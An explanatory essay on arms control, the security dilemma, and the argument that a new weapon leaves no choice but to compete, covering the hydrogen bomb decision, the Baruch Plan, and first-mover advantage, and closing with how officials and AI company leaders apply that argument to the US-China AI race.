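# Arms control and de-escalation when new technology drives strategic competition

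## Arms control, de-escalation and why rivals arm

Arms control is any agreed or reciprocated restraint on building, deploying or using weapons, including restraint that stops well short of disarmament. States practise it with enemies as well as friends. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. The agreements include demilitarised zones, bans on chemical weapons and terms that victors imposed on the defeated, such as the Treaty of Versailles. She finds their rarity puzzling because an arms race costs both sides money and endangers them, and an agreement could in principle reduce the expense and the danger.

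The most widely used definition of arms control comes from *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin. In a passage that Michael Krepon reproduces in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), they argue that the military relationship between enemies is never pure conflict, since both want to avoid a war that neither seeks. They say arms control aims to make war less likely, to make it less destructive if it comes, and to make preparing for it cheaper.

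These aims do not include getting rid of weapons. Schelling, in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960, reprinted 2005), had already argued that rivals might sensibly negotiate for fewer weapons, more weapons, or different ones, and that a good arrangement could cost money instead of saving it. He also did not think a treaty was essential. The superpowers had by then paused their nuclear tests for some time without signing anything, and Schelling counted the pause as arms control because each side would probably have resumed testing if the other had. None of this requires trust, and he suspected that rivals who pretend to trust each other have more trouble seeing where their interests overlap.

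Schelling and Halperin's definition of arms control is broad enough to include hotlines and advance notice of military exercises. Such steps, usually called confidence-building measures, reduce misunderstanding without limiting any weapon.

De-escalation means steps that lower the intensity of a crisis, a conflict or a military rivalry. These steps need not involve weapons. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives an example from the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. When the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev signalled that he was willing to withdraw his missiles from Cuba, he also assured President Kennedy that Moscow knew it could not attack the United States successfully. Washington therefore had no reason to strike first in self-defence.

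### Two kinds of stability

Schelling blamed much of the danger of his time on technology. Over the previous fifteen years, he wrote, new weapons had increased the advantage of starting a war, cut the time for decisions and made it harder for either side to predict what the other would have next. Strategists judged such weapons by whether they made the rivalry more stable, and came to distinguish two main kinds of stability. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first in a crisis, and arms-race stability means that neither side gains much by building more or newer weapons.

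An arms race and an incentive to strike first can each exist without the other. Two states whose missiles would survive any attack have no reason to strike first, yet they may keep adding missiles because each believes that third countries see larger arsenals as a sign of resolve. Conversely, a treaty might freeze two arsenals of unprotected missiles, but in a crisis each side would still have good reason to fire before the other destroyed its missiles on the ground.

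Analysts now apply the standard of strategic stability to cyber capabilities and artificial intelligence, according to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a 2026 essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, although strategists have never agreed on how to define it. The essay also points out that governments do not always want stability. In July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Schelling advised Kennedy to plan for limited nuclear strikes to frighten Soviet leaders into backing down, though he had written with Halperin about avoiding nuclear war at almost the same time. The United States had promised to defend West Berlin against much larger conventional forces, and a nuclear threat on an ally's behalf is hard to believe if carrying it out would be suicidal. Jervis had offered a partial answer in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*. Leaders cannot be sure of controlling a fight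 once it starts, so even a limited response carries some risk of all-out war. That risk can deter an attack on an ally when both superpowers' nuclear forces are safe from a first strike.

### The security dilemma

Two states may arm against each other even though neither wants to attack. Jervis explains this by the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make another less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours. States have fewer ways to protect themselves without threatening others, and no higher authority can make other states keep their promises.

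Jervis's main example is naval. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany began building a powerful navy before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct. The German navy was aimed at Britain, but the British overlooked that German colonies and merchant ships were vulnerable to the Royal Navy, as every German planner knew.

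Failures of empathy make the dilemma worse. A government sure of its own peaceful intentions tends to assume that its rival is sure of them too, so it takes any objection as evidence of aggression. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told a Senate committee that any nation that saw the new NATO treaty as directed against it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no one pursues.

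Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. One is the offence-defence balance, which is whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. He divides this into two questions. The first, which bears mainly on arms races, is whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar spent on attacking forces. If each side can offset the other's latest increase by spending half as much, an initial 100 million dollars provokes 50 million, then 25 million, and the total never exceeds 200 million. If each side must spend one and a half times as much, the increases run 100 million, 150 million, 225 million and grow without limit. The second question, which governs crisis stability, is whether it is better to attack or to wait with the forces already in hand.

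The other variable is whether offensive weapons can be told apart from defensive ones. When they can, a peaceful state can protect itself without frightening its neighbours, an aggressor gives warning by what it buys, and an obvious arms control agreement would be to ban the weapons useful for attack. Combining the two variables gives four situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
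|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive weapons look alike** | Most dangerous. Peaceful states behave like aggressors. Europe before 1914 comes closest. | The dilemma persists, but careful states can all be fairly secure. Most periods of history fit here. |
| **Offensive and defensive weapons differ** | No dilemma, but aggression may succeed. States get warning of it. | Safest. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons. |

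Europe's place in the table depends on what its leaders believed. Before 1914 most of them expected a short war that the attacker would win, and once war seemed likely they hurried to mobilise first. But trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that the powers would have been in the safest of the four situations if they had understood the weapons they already owned. In the 1930s Britain and France made the opposite mistake of expecting the defence to keep its advantage, and German armour broke through in 1940. These cases give little reason to trust first impressions of whether a new weapon favours attack.

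It is also hard to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive because they can only be used against aircraft that come within range. Delegates to the disarmament conferences between the world wars spent much of their time on the distinction without settling it. Sir John Simon, Britain's foreign secretary, told the sceptics among them that some cases are clear even if the boundary is blurred. Fortifications, for example, are defensive because they can shelter an army but cannot occupy territory. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) surveys critics who go further. Some deny that weapons divide into stabilising and destabilising kinds at all, and others doubt that governments consider such categories when they make foreign policy.

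Another objection is that some states arm because they intend to attack, and reassuring them is dangerous. Jervis accepts this, writing that British conciliation of Germany helped to bring on the war of 1939, even if insecurity and threats helped to bring on the war of 1914. The security dilemma therefore describes only some rivalries, and a government may not know whether it describes its own.

### A payoff table

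In March 1903 W. G. Nicholson, writing for the British army, considered whether to extend a railway from Quetta, in British India, to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built a line, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia built one, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money without improving or worsening its position. He concluded that building was the better choice. Jervis, who reprints the passage, points out that Nicholson never considered a fourth outcome, in which neither side builds.

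The table below shows illustrative payoffs for all four outcomes. A's payoff comes first in each cell, and T is the payoff to a state that arms while the other refrains.

| | B refrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | 0, T |
| **A arms** | T, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to arm, and T, the payoff for arming while the other refrains, is 4. If B refrains, A gets 4 by arming and 3 by refraining. If B arms, A gets 1 by arming and 0 by refraining. A therefore does better by arming whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Both arm and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had refrained. Game theorists call this the Prisoner's Dilemma.

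Now suppose T is 2, perhaps because a lead in this weapon would gain its owner little of value. The game becomes a Stag Hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them can leave to chase a rabbit. A now does best by doing whatever B does, so A's decision depends on the probability *p* that B will refrain. A's average payoff is 3*p* from refraining and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from arming. The two are equal when *p* is one half, and A does better to refrain when *p* is higher.

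That threshold is sensitive to how bad the outcome is for a side that refrains alone. If the payoff for refraining alone is −8 instead of 0, A needs to be at least 90% sure that B will refrain before refraining makes sense. Americans who argued over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb disagreed about this payoff more than about Soviet intentions. Opponents thought the country's margin of safety was large enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe. By the same logic, some American analysts around 1960 hoped that the Soviet Union would put its missiles in hardened shelters, because a rival that could survive being cheated would need less reassurance before it held back.

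Governments seldom know which of these games they are playing. Downs, Rocke and Siverson point out in *Arms Races and Cooperation* that different arms races reflect different preferences, and poor intelligence and deliberate misrepresentation make it hard to tell what the other side prefers. A government that mistakes a Stag Hunt for a Prisoner's Dilemma will arm even though both sides could have shown restraint.

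### When the game repeats

Rivals usually face the same choice year after year, and repetition changes the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose again that T = 4, and that each side refrains from arming until it discovers that the other has cheated, after which it arms for good. The discount factor, δ, is the value a government places today on a payoff of 1 in the next round, and it is close to 1 for a patient government.

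If both refrain for ever, each receives 3 in every round, a stream worth 3/(1 − δ) today. Suppose instead that one side arms in secret and the other finds out and responds after *n* rounds. The cheater collects 4 in each of those rounds and 1 in every round that follows, which is worth (4 − 3δⁿ)/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 4 − 3δⁿ, or

δⁿ ≥ 1/3.

If cheating is detected after a single round, a discount factor of about 0.33 is enough to sustain the agreement, so even rather impatient governments will keep it. The required factor rises to about 0.80 if detection takes five rounds and about 0.90 if it takes ten. Two governments that value next year's payoff at 85% of this year's can sustain an agreement if cheating comes to light within six years, but not if it takes seven. Slow detection therefore undermines restraint even between patient rivals who would both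 be better off under the agreement than in an arms race.

The larger the payoff from arming alone, the sooner cheating must be discovered. In general δⁿ must be at least (T − 3)/(T − 1), so if that payoff is 10 instead of 4, the same two governments need to discover cheating within one year. The calculation also favours restraint in some respects, because it assumes that the game has no known last round, that nobody raises a false alarm, and that the injured side can still bring the cheater's payoff down to 1 once it discovers the cheating. The last assumption would fail if a secret programme produced a decisive weapon before anyone noticed.

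Much of arms control practice is meant to make *n* smaller. Vaynman writes that more intrusive monitoring makes detecting a violation more likely and faster, though inspectors may also learn things that would help their own side in a war. Jervis adds Schelling's earlier suggestion of breaking one large exchange into a series of small ones. Each side can then see whether the other has kept its part before going further, and it loses little if the other has not.

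## The argument that a new weapon leaves no choice but to compete

Governments that build a new weapon often explain that they had no choice. The reasoning behind that claim is the necessity argument, which has four premises:

1. Whoever has the weapon first gains an advantage from which the other side cannot recover.
2. The rival will build the weapon whatever we do.
3. Nobody can check a promise not to build it at an acceptable price.
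4. Waiting to talk costs more than acting now.

The conclusion is that a state should build first and negotiate later. The argument doesn't require an aggressive government, because a leader who wishes nobody had the weapon could accept all four premises and still order it built.

A leader who is certain that the rival will build the weapon needs little other reason to build it too. In the payoff table above, a state that faces an armed rival gets 1 by arming and 0 by refraining, so it should arm even if a late starter could catch up and inspection were easy. The other premises explain the hurry and the refusal to talk. If the winner's advantage is permanent, speed matters. If nobody can check a promise, a bargain is impossible even with a rival that would hold back if the other side did too. And if waiting is too dangerous, there is no time to find out whether the rival would hold back.

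The risk of waiting depends largely on how decisive a lead would be. Suppose that a delay for talks has a probability *q* of producing an agreement worth *G* more than an arms race, and a probability *p* of letting the rival get ahead, which would mean a loss of *L*. The delay is worthwhile when *qG* is greater than *pL*. In the table *G* is 2, the difference between mutual restraint and mutual arming. If *q* is 10% and the loss from falling behind is 1, the delay is worthwhile as long as *p* is below 20%. If the loss is 100, *p* must be below 0.2%, so anyone who believes that a lead is decisive will reject almost any delay.

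The argument also relies on the unstated assumption that a state is better off having the weapon than facing it without one. This is usually plausible, but it can be false if older weapons deter the rival just as well or if the new weapon endangers its owner. The advice to negotiate later is also hard to carry out, because a state with a permanent advantage has little reason to bargain it away, and its rival has little reason to accept limits that would keep it behind.

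If one premise is false, a more limited conclusion may survive.

| Premise that fails | What may still follow |
|---|---|
| The first to have the weapon gains a permanent advantage | Continue research, and build if the rival does. |
| The rival will build whatever we do | Offer to hold back for as long as the rival does. |
| Nobody can check a promise at an acceptable price | Limit the activities that each side can observe, and continue the rest. |
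| Waiting costs more than acting now | Talk before taking a step that is hard to reverse, such as a first test. |

### The hydrogen bomb decision

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb and ended the American monopoly. Some American scientists and officials responded by calling for a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to ignite a fusion reaction in deuterium, a form of hydrogen. Nobody yet knew how to make one, and Physics Today's *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* describes it as "an idea without an implementation".

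Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told fellow commissioners on 5 October 1949 that a hydrogen bomb effort on the scale of the wartime atomic project was "the way to stay ahead". McGeorge Bundy, later national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reconstructed the debate in a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books. He found that the early pressure came from scientific enthusiasts, among them the physicist Edward Teller, and their political supporters. When commission staff asked the military what it would use hydrogen bombs for, it was slow to answer.

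The commission's scientific advisers opposed the project. The General Advisory Committee (1949), under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, reported on 30 October that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. The bomb would be some hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones. Because deuterium was cheap, designers could keep adding more, and only the difficulty of delivering the bomb would limit its size. All the members present hoped to avoid developing the bomb, but they disagreed about what the United States should promise.

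Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unconditional commitment not to build it because they thought the danger to mankind outweighed any military advantage. If the Soviet Union used such a weapon, they wrote, the United States could retaliate with comparable effect using its large stock of atomic bombs. This challenged the assumption that a state must have whatever its rival has. They also hoped American restraint would set an example. Secretary of State Dean Acheson could not see why it would influence Moscow, and Bundy writes that neither Oppenheimer nor his colleague James Conant ever gave a solid reason to think it would.

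The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed that the president invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. They argued that the pledge could work without inspectors, because another country's preparations would lead to a test that the United States could probably detect "by available physical means". American instruments had picked up the Soviet atomic explosion weeks before. According to the committee's main report, only a full test could show whether a design worked, so a country that never tested could never be confident that it had the weapon.

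President Truman never considered this proposal. The Joint Chiefs of Staff persuaded him by arguing that the United States could not tolerate the Soviet Union being the only country with a hydrogen bomb, and that unilateral American restraint would not stop others from developing one. On 31 January 1950 he met Acheson, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, for seven minutes. According to Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" When they all nodded, he said, "we have no choice."

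Truman had asked what the Soviet Union was able to do. Whether it would build the bomb "whatever we do" is a different question, and the answer depends on how Stalin would have responded to an offer. The Joint Chiefs had considered only what would happen if the United States held back and received nothing in return. The hurry was only partly military, because journalists had begun writing about the secret debate in January and Truman wanted to decide before the public joined in.

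### Bundy's missed opportunity and Stalin's likely response

Bundy thought Truman had made the right decision on the evidence before him, but he complained that nobody had shown the president a third option, a ban on thermonuclear tests. Such a ban would have allowed theoretical work to continue, and it would not have required inspectors on Soviet territory, whom Stalin would never have accepted. The ban had to come before the first test, because afterwards at least one side would know how to make the weapon.

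The last attempt came in 1952, when a State Department panel on disarmament, again under Oppenheimer, recommended postponing the first American test. Vannevar Bush, who had led American science during the war, made the same case privately to Acheson. By then Acheson thought the project had too much technical success and political support to stop, and Bundy writes that nobody asked Truman to delay the test for the sake of a ban. The device, called Mike, exploded on 1 November with a force of 10 megatons. Bundy was close to these events, having worked with Oppenheimer on nuclear advice in the early 1950s, according to a Los Angeles Times (1988) review of his later book.

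Strauss believed that Truman had acted just in time, since the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon less than a year after Mike. But the historian David Holloway, in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), puts the yield of that test, in August 1953, at about 400 kilotons, one twenty-fifth of Mike's. The Soviet Union did not test a two-stage weapon like the American one until November 1955. Herbert York, a former weapons scientist whose analysis Bundy cites, asked what would have happened if the United States had done nothing until the 1953 Soviet test. In his worst plausible case, the United States would have tested an equivalent of Mike in April 1956, five months after the Soviet two-stage test.

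York added that the much larger American stock of atomic bombs would have protected the country in the meantime. Holloway cites some evidence that atomic bombs were a poor substitute for hydrogen bombs. A study at the Russian weapons laboratory concluded that the roughly 1,000 American bombs of 1953 could not have won a war against the Soviet Union, whereas the thermonuclear arsenal of 1957 could have turned it into a radioactive desert. But that arsenal took years to build, so the study does not show that a lead of a few months would have been decisive. Bundy's objection to York was that any president who renounced the bomb unilaterally would have suffered the heaviest political damage if the Soviet Union had then appeared to get it first.

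It is harder to know whether Stalin would have agreed to a ban and kept it. The Soviet Union had begun work well before Truman's announcement. In 1948, after the spy Klaus Fuchs supplied information about American ideas, it set up two groups to study designs, and in the summer of 1949 its leading physicists recommended going ahead. But Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the Soviet nuclear programme, was preoccupied with the atomic bomb and did not act on their advice. He asked for draft decrees only after Truman's announcement, and Stalin signed them in late February 1950. In his covering letter, Beria justified the expense by saying that the enemy was going to have such a weapon.

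The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (2014) instead attributes the high-priority programme to the atomic test of August 1949. Holloway's dating is more convincing because it rests on the decrees and the letter. It shows that the American decision affected when the Soviet Union committed itself, and perhaps how heavily, but not that Stalin would have held back if the United States had. Andrei Sakharov, who devised the design tested in 1953, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have pressed on either way. Stalin's record fits this judgement. Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* describes how Stalin adopted a policy of deliberate stubbornness after 1945 because he feared that compromise would invite more pressure.

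Sakharov was writing about restraint that the Soviet Union could exploit. A test ban would have been harder to exploit, because the United States could have resumed work as soon as it detected a Soviet test. The Americans might also have lost less in the meantime than they feared, because Fuchs's information concerned an early design that failed, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) quotes the physicist Hans Bethe's conclusion that a Soviet programme based on it "must have led to the same failure".

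Even so, the ban had problems that Fermi and Rabi did not address, including that only the United States could have monitored it well. Holloway says that months after the Mike test, Soviet officials were not certain it had been thermonuclear and did not know its yield. Soviet aircraft were collecting radioactive debris by 1954, but under a ban in 1950, Stalin would have had to rely on American openness or on news of an explosion too large to hide.

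Negotiators would also have had to decide what counted as a thermonuclear test. The General Advisory Committee itself supported work on boosters, which use a little fusion to improve an atomic bomb. A limit on explosive power would not have settled this, because the 500-kiloton atomic bomb that the United States exploded two weeks after Mike was more powerful than the first Soviet thermonuclear device.

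Bundy's case is strongest as a criticism of how Truman decided. He did not claim that Stalin would have accepted a ban, or that a ban would have lasted. Making the offer would have risked little, because the United States could have continued its research while Moscow considered it. If Moscow had refused, Truman could still have built the bomb, and he would have had better grounds for saying that he had no choice.

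### Whether technology drives arms races

The premise that the rival will build whatever we build often draws support from technological determinism, the view that technology advances by its own logic and governments can only adapt. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said something close to this in a speech on 18 September 1967, which Michael Krepon excerpts in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014). McNamara described a "mad momentum" in nuclear weaponry and said that once a weapon works, pressure from many directions leads governments to buy far more of it than they need.

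In the same speech he put forward the action-reaction model, in which each side's build-up, or even the prospect of one, causes the other to respond. If technology alone drives both sides, nothing one side does will slow the other, but if each is responding to the other, a government may be able to slow its rival by slowing down itself. The action-reaction model therefore counts against the necessity argument, although people often cite arms races as proof of that argument.

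Worst-case planning linked action to reaction. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967), McNamara said that security required preparing for the "worst plausible case", which in practice meant responding to forces the Soviet Union had not yet built. He added that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. It had more than 2,200 weapons on alert, and he estimated that 400 of them could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Some of the surplus was meant to cover losses in a surprise attack. But McNamara had also told Kennedy in 1962 that he favoured calculating the strategic forces required and buying twice as many.

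The strategist Albert Wohlstetter called the action-reaction idea a "portentous tautology". In two 1974 essays, beginning with *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, he compared the forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers that defense secretaries had given Congress during the 1960s with what the Soviet Union later deployed. Most of the forecasts were too low, though they should have been too high if worst-case thinking had driven American policy. He also found that American spending on strategic forces, in real terms, and the total explosive power of the stockpile had both fallen since the early 1960s, while Soviet forces grew.

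This is strong evidence against a simple spiral in which each side keeps overestimating the other and spending more. But the forecasts he compared came after the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many Americans greatly overestimated Soviet missile production and the United States expanded its own forces. Spending and explosive power also do not measure every kind of competition, since the United States was by then putting several warheads on each missile. Harold Brown, defense secretary under President Carter, doubted that restraint worked because, in his experience, the Soviet Union built up whether the United States built up or slowed down.

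The sociologist Donald MacKenzie challenged determinism more directly in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance. He attributed decades of steady improvement in missile accuracy to particular organisations rather than to natural progress. These included Charles Stark Draper's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which promoted ever more precise guidance, and the US Air Force, which wanted to destroy military targets. The US Navy at first accepted less accuracy for its submarine missiles, which were meant to threaten cities. Airlines used related navigation systems, but once these were accurate enough for flying, the airlines cared more about cost and reliability. Designers kept improving accuracy where institutions paid for it, and their expectation that it would improve helped bring the improvement about.

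Governments have repeated chances to change course on a weapon that depends on budgets and laboratories, though institutions can be as hard to stop as any technical trend, as when Acheson refused to delay the 1952 test. Kühn (2019) similarly argues in *Can We Still Regulate Emerging Technologies?* that past governments often used technical working groups to adapt treaties to new weapons. He blames recent failures more on declining political interest than on the technology.

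### The same argument about AI

American officials and company leaders now apply the necessity argument to artificial intelligence. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued for restricting sales of advanced chips to China. He wrote that a temporary American lead might become a durable advantage because AI systems may help to build better ones. In March 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used the argument in a dispute over copyright, telling the White House that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted material and American companies could not.

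In a May 2025 interview, the *New York Times* asked Vice President J. D. Vance whether the United States should pause if AI became dangerous. He said he did not know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then be subject to Chinese AI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, made unchallenged American technological dominance the goal.

By January 2026 Amodei was also making the claim about checking. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that authoritarian countries would keep developing AI if democracies stopped, and that he did not see how to persuade them otherwise without any real means of enforcement. He proposed denying China chips and using the resulting lead to develop AI more carefully, which is less sweeping than "build first and negotiate later". That month Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to accept that moving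 too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI systems that do not reliably do what their users intend. His instruction applied the premise about the risk of waiting to safety as well as diplomacy.

Chinese leaders have also called for urgent effort, though in public they speak more of catching up and self-reliance than of winning. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping said China must recognise its gaps in AI and redouble its efforts, and he called for hardware and software under China's own control. In October 2025, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in core technologies, including chips, as part of its priorities for the five-year plan that began in 2026. Chinese leaders have also offered to cooperate, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation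 and warned that AI could become exclusive to a few countries and companies.

These statements show that both governments intend to compete, but not that either would compete regardless of what the other did. China's drive for its own chips is partly a response to American export controls, as the action-reaction model would predict. Li's offer did not commit China to slow down, so Vance's uncertainty about a Chinese pause was reasonable. But that uncertainty was a reason to find out what Beijing would accept in return for a pause, a question Truman never put to Stalin.

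## Whether being first gives an advantage that lasts

The premise that the first state to have a weapon gains a permanent advantage combines three claims: that one side is ahead, that it can turn its lead into political gains, and that the lead lasts. Either of the last two can be true without the other. A state may stay ahead for years and gain little from it, or use a brief lead to win something it keeps.

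### What the atomic monopoly won

Few states have had a clearer lead than the United States had between its first atomic test, in July 1945, and the first Soviet test, in August 1949. Americans disagreed about how long the monopoly would last. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant told the secretary of war that any country with good scientific resources could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, expected the Soviet Union to take closer to twenty years. In July 1949, eight weeks before the Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency still thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Using the bomb also helped to end the monopoly. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), the bombing of Japan led the Soviet Union to speed up its programme and Britain to restart its own.

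Political gains are harder to find. In February 1948 Communists took power in Czechoslovakia, and that June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The United States then had about 50 atomic bombs, probably too few to defeat the Soviet Union quickly. It supplied the city by air and sent B-29 bombers to Britain, though these could not carry atomic weapons. Holloway describes Stalin's policy of deliberate stubbornness, which was partly meant to show that the bomb did not frighten him.

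The monopoly may still have prevented worse Soviet actions. Soviet forces did not shoot down the planes of the Berlin airlift, and the bomb allowed the United States to send most of its soldiers home while still protecting Western Europe. Nobody can show what Stalin would have done if the United States had not had the bomb. But deterring an attack is easier than forcing a rival to make concessions, and the monopoly never clearly forced Moscow to make any.

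### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The United States also tried to bargain with its lead. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer as its leading adviser, proposed an international authority to run the dangerous parts of atomic energy, from uranium mines to reactors. The committee wanted the authority to do research as well as police others, because inspectors who fell behind the science would not recognise a threat. A Los Alamos National Laboratory account describes the scheme as relying more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment. Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present it to the United Nations that June. Baruch added penalties for violators and insisted that no great power could veto them.

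Days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require their owners to destroy them within three months. The Soviet Union would keep its veto. The two plans differed most over whether the ban or international controls should come first. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that Baruch wanted the United States to reduce its arsenal in stages, each one only after the corresponding controls were working. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban first because they thought the Americans could otherwise use their monopoly to coerce the other negotiating countries.

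Whether controls or disarmament came first, one side would have been exposed. If controls came first, the Soviet Union would have had to stop its own bomb programme and open its territory to inspectors while the United States still had bombs, and the inspectors' surveys could have helped American planners choose targets. If disarmament came first, the United States would have given up its bombs before anyone could check for a secret Soviet programme. American officials were unwilling to do this because, according to OSTI's *International Control*, they saw Soviet troops as a threat to Europe while their own conventional forces were rapidly shrinking.

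Following Schelling's advice to break large exchanges into smaller stages could have reduced these risks, but it could not have removed the difference in knowledge. American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb after dismantling the last one, while Soviet scientists would have had to stop before learning how.

The UN commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none at the end of December 1946. The Soviet Union abstained, and its opposition in the Security Council ended any chance of the plan taking effect. A better sequence might not have saved it. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure overdetermined, because mistrust had been growing since early 1945 and the two governments had conflicting interests around the world. They also find that the US administration had given up whatever hope it had by mid-1946. Carnegie Endowment (2005) adds that Stalin would not accept any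 plan that limited Soviet sovereignty. States that are behind often take a similar position, because a freeze on the technology looks to them like a way to preserve the other side's lead.

### Whether superiority matters once both sides can retaliate

After 1949 the question changed from whether a monopoly was useful to whether a larger or better arsenal was. Jervis argued in his 1989 book *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* that superiority is useless once each side can absorb an attack and still destroy the attacker. A country with ten times as many warheads as its enemy cannot use the extra ones to protect its cities. He expected secure retaliation to make war between nuclear powers very unlikely and the status quo easy to defend. He regarded much of the superpowers' later competition as a failure to understand this.

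Keir Lieber and Daryl Press reply that a state can lose its ability to retaliate. *The New Era of Counterforce*, their 2017 article, examines counterforce, meaning attacks on the other side's nuclear weapons. It estimates that one American submarine-launched warhead had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and about an 80% chance by 2017. Better sensors were also making mobile missiles and submarines easier to find. If technology can take away a rival's deterrent, or restore one's own, states have a reason to keep competing after both sides have built large arsenals.

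High accuracy does not by itself make a first strike attractive. Suppose an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of 200 weapons, and that each attack succeeds or fails independently. On average ten weapons survive, and the chance of destroying all 200 is about 1 in 28,000. The attacker needs a success rate of nearly 99.7% against each weapon to have even odds of destroying them all. But the assumption of independence matters, because one successful attack on a command system might disable many weapons together.

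In *The Revolution That Failed* (2020), Brendan Green explains why both superpowers kept competing through the 1970s and 1980s. American officials doubted that the nuclear stalemate was secure, or that allies and enemies would all see it as a stalemate. They also thought the United States could gain from competing on the quality of weapons. Research by Green and Austin Long suggests that Soviet leaders did worry about whether their forces could retaliate.

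Jervis's argument better explains what leaders could do with superiority, since neither superpower ever came close to a first strike it could trust to work. Lieber, Press and Green are better at explaining what leaders feared. Even if a state could never safely use its lead, that lead may still alarm a rival enough to make it build more.

### The closing-window problem

A state that expects to fall behind a rival may choose to fight while it still has a good chance of winning, rather than just build. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when war is costly and both would do better to agree on its likely result in advance. One of his answers is that a state growing stronger can promise to be generous later, but nothing will stop it from demanding more once it has the power.

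Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), showed that large, rapid shifts in power cause bargaining to fail in this way. A simplified version of the reasoning takes a prize worth 1 today and *F* over all later years. The declining state would win a war with probability *p* now and *p′* later, and a war at either time would leave only a share *s* of the prize for the winner. Fighting now is worth *sp*(1 + *F*) to the declining state. In a peaceful settlement its rival can give it at most the whole of today's prize. After that, it can count only on what it could get by fighting later, which is *sp′F*. It does better to fight now when

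*sF*(*p* − *p′*) > 1 − *sp*.

Let *F* be 10, and let the declining state's chance of winning fall from 60% to 50%. If war destroys a tenth of the prize, the left side is 0.9 and the right side is 0.46, so the state fights even though its rival has offered everything it can today. If war destroys nine tenths of the prize, as a nuclear war might, the left side falls to 0.1 and the right side rises to 0.94. Peace is then much better for the declining state, and it remains better even if the state expects no chance of winning a later war.

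That last result depends on how much the future is worth. If *F* is 20, a state that expects to become helpless is better off fighting now, even if the war destroys nine tenths of the prize. Telling a rival that one's lead will be total and permanent is therefore dangerous, whether or not the claim is true.

As the United States lost its monopoly on atomic weapons, some Americans called for a preventive war against the Soviet Union before the remaining advantage disappeared. NSC-68, a secret policy review of April 1950, rejected the idea on the grounds that an atomic attack would probably not force the Soviets to surrender and that many Americans would find a surprise attack morally repugnant.

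### Whether a lead in AI would last

Amodei argues that automating AI research might make a temporary lead in AI durable. If AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, a company or country that is slightly ahead can use its systems to build better ones sooner, then use those to speed up its research further. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) call fully autonomous AI research an "intelligence recursion" and consider it the most plausible route to dominance. They expect it to produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task.

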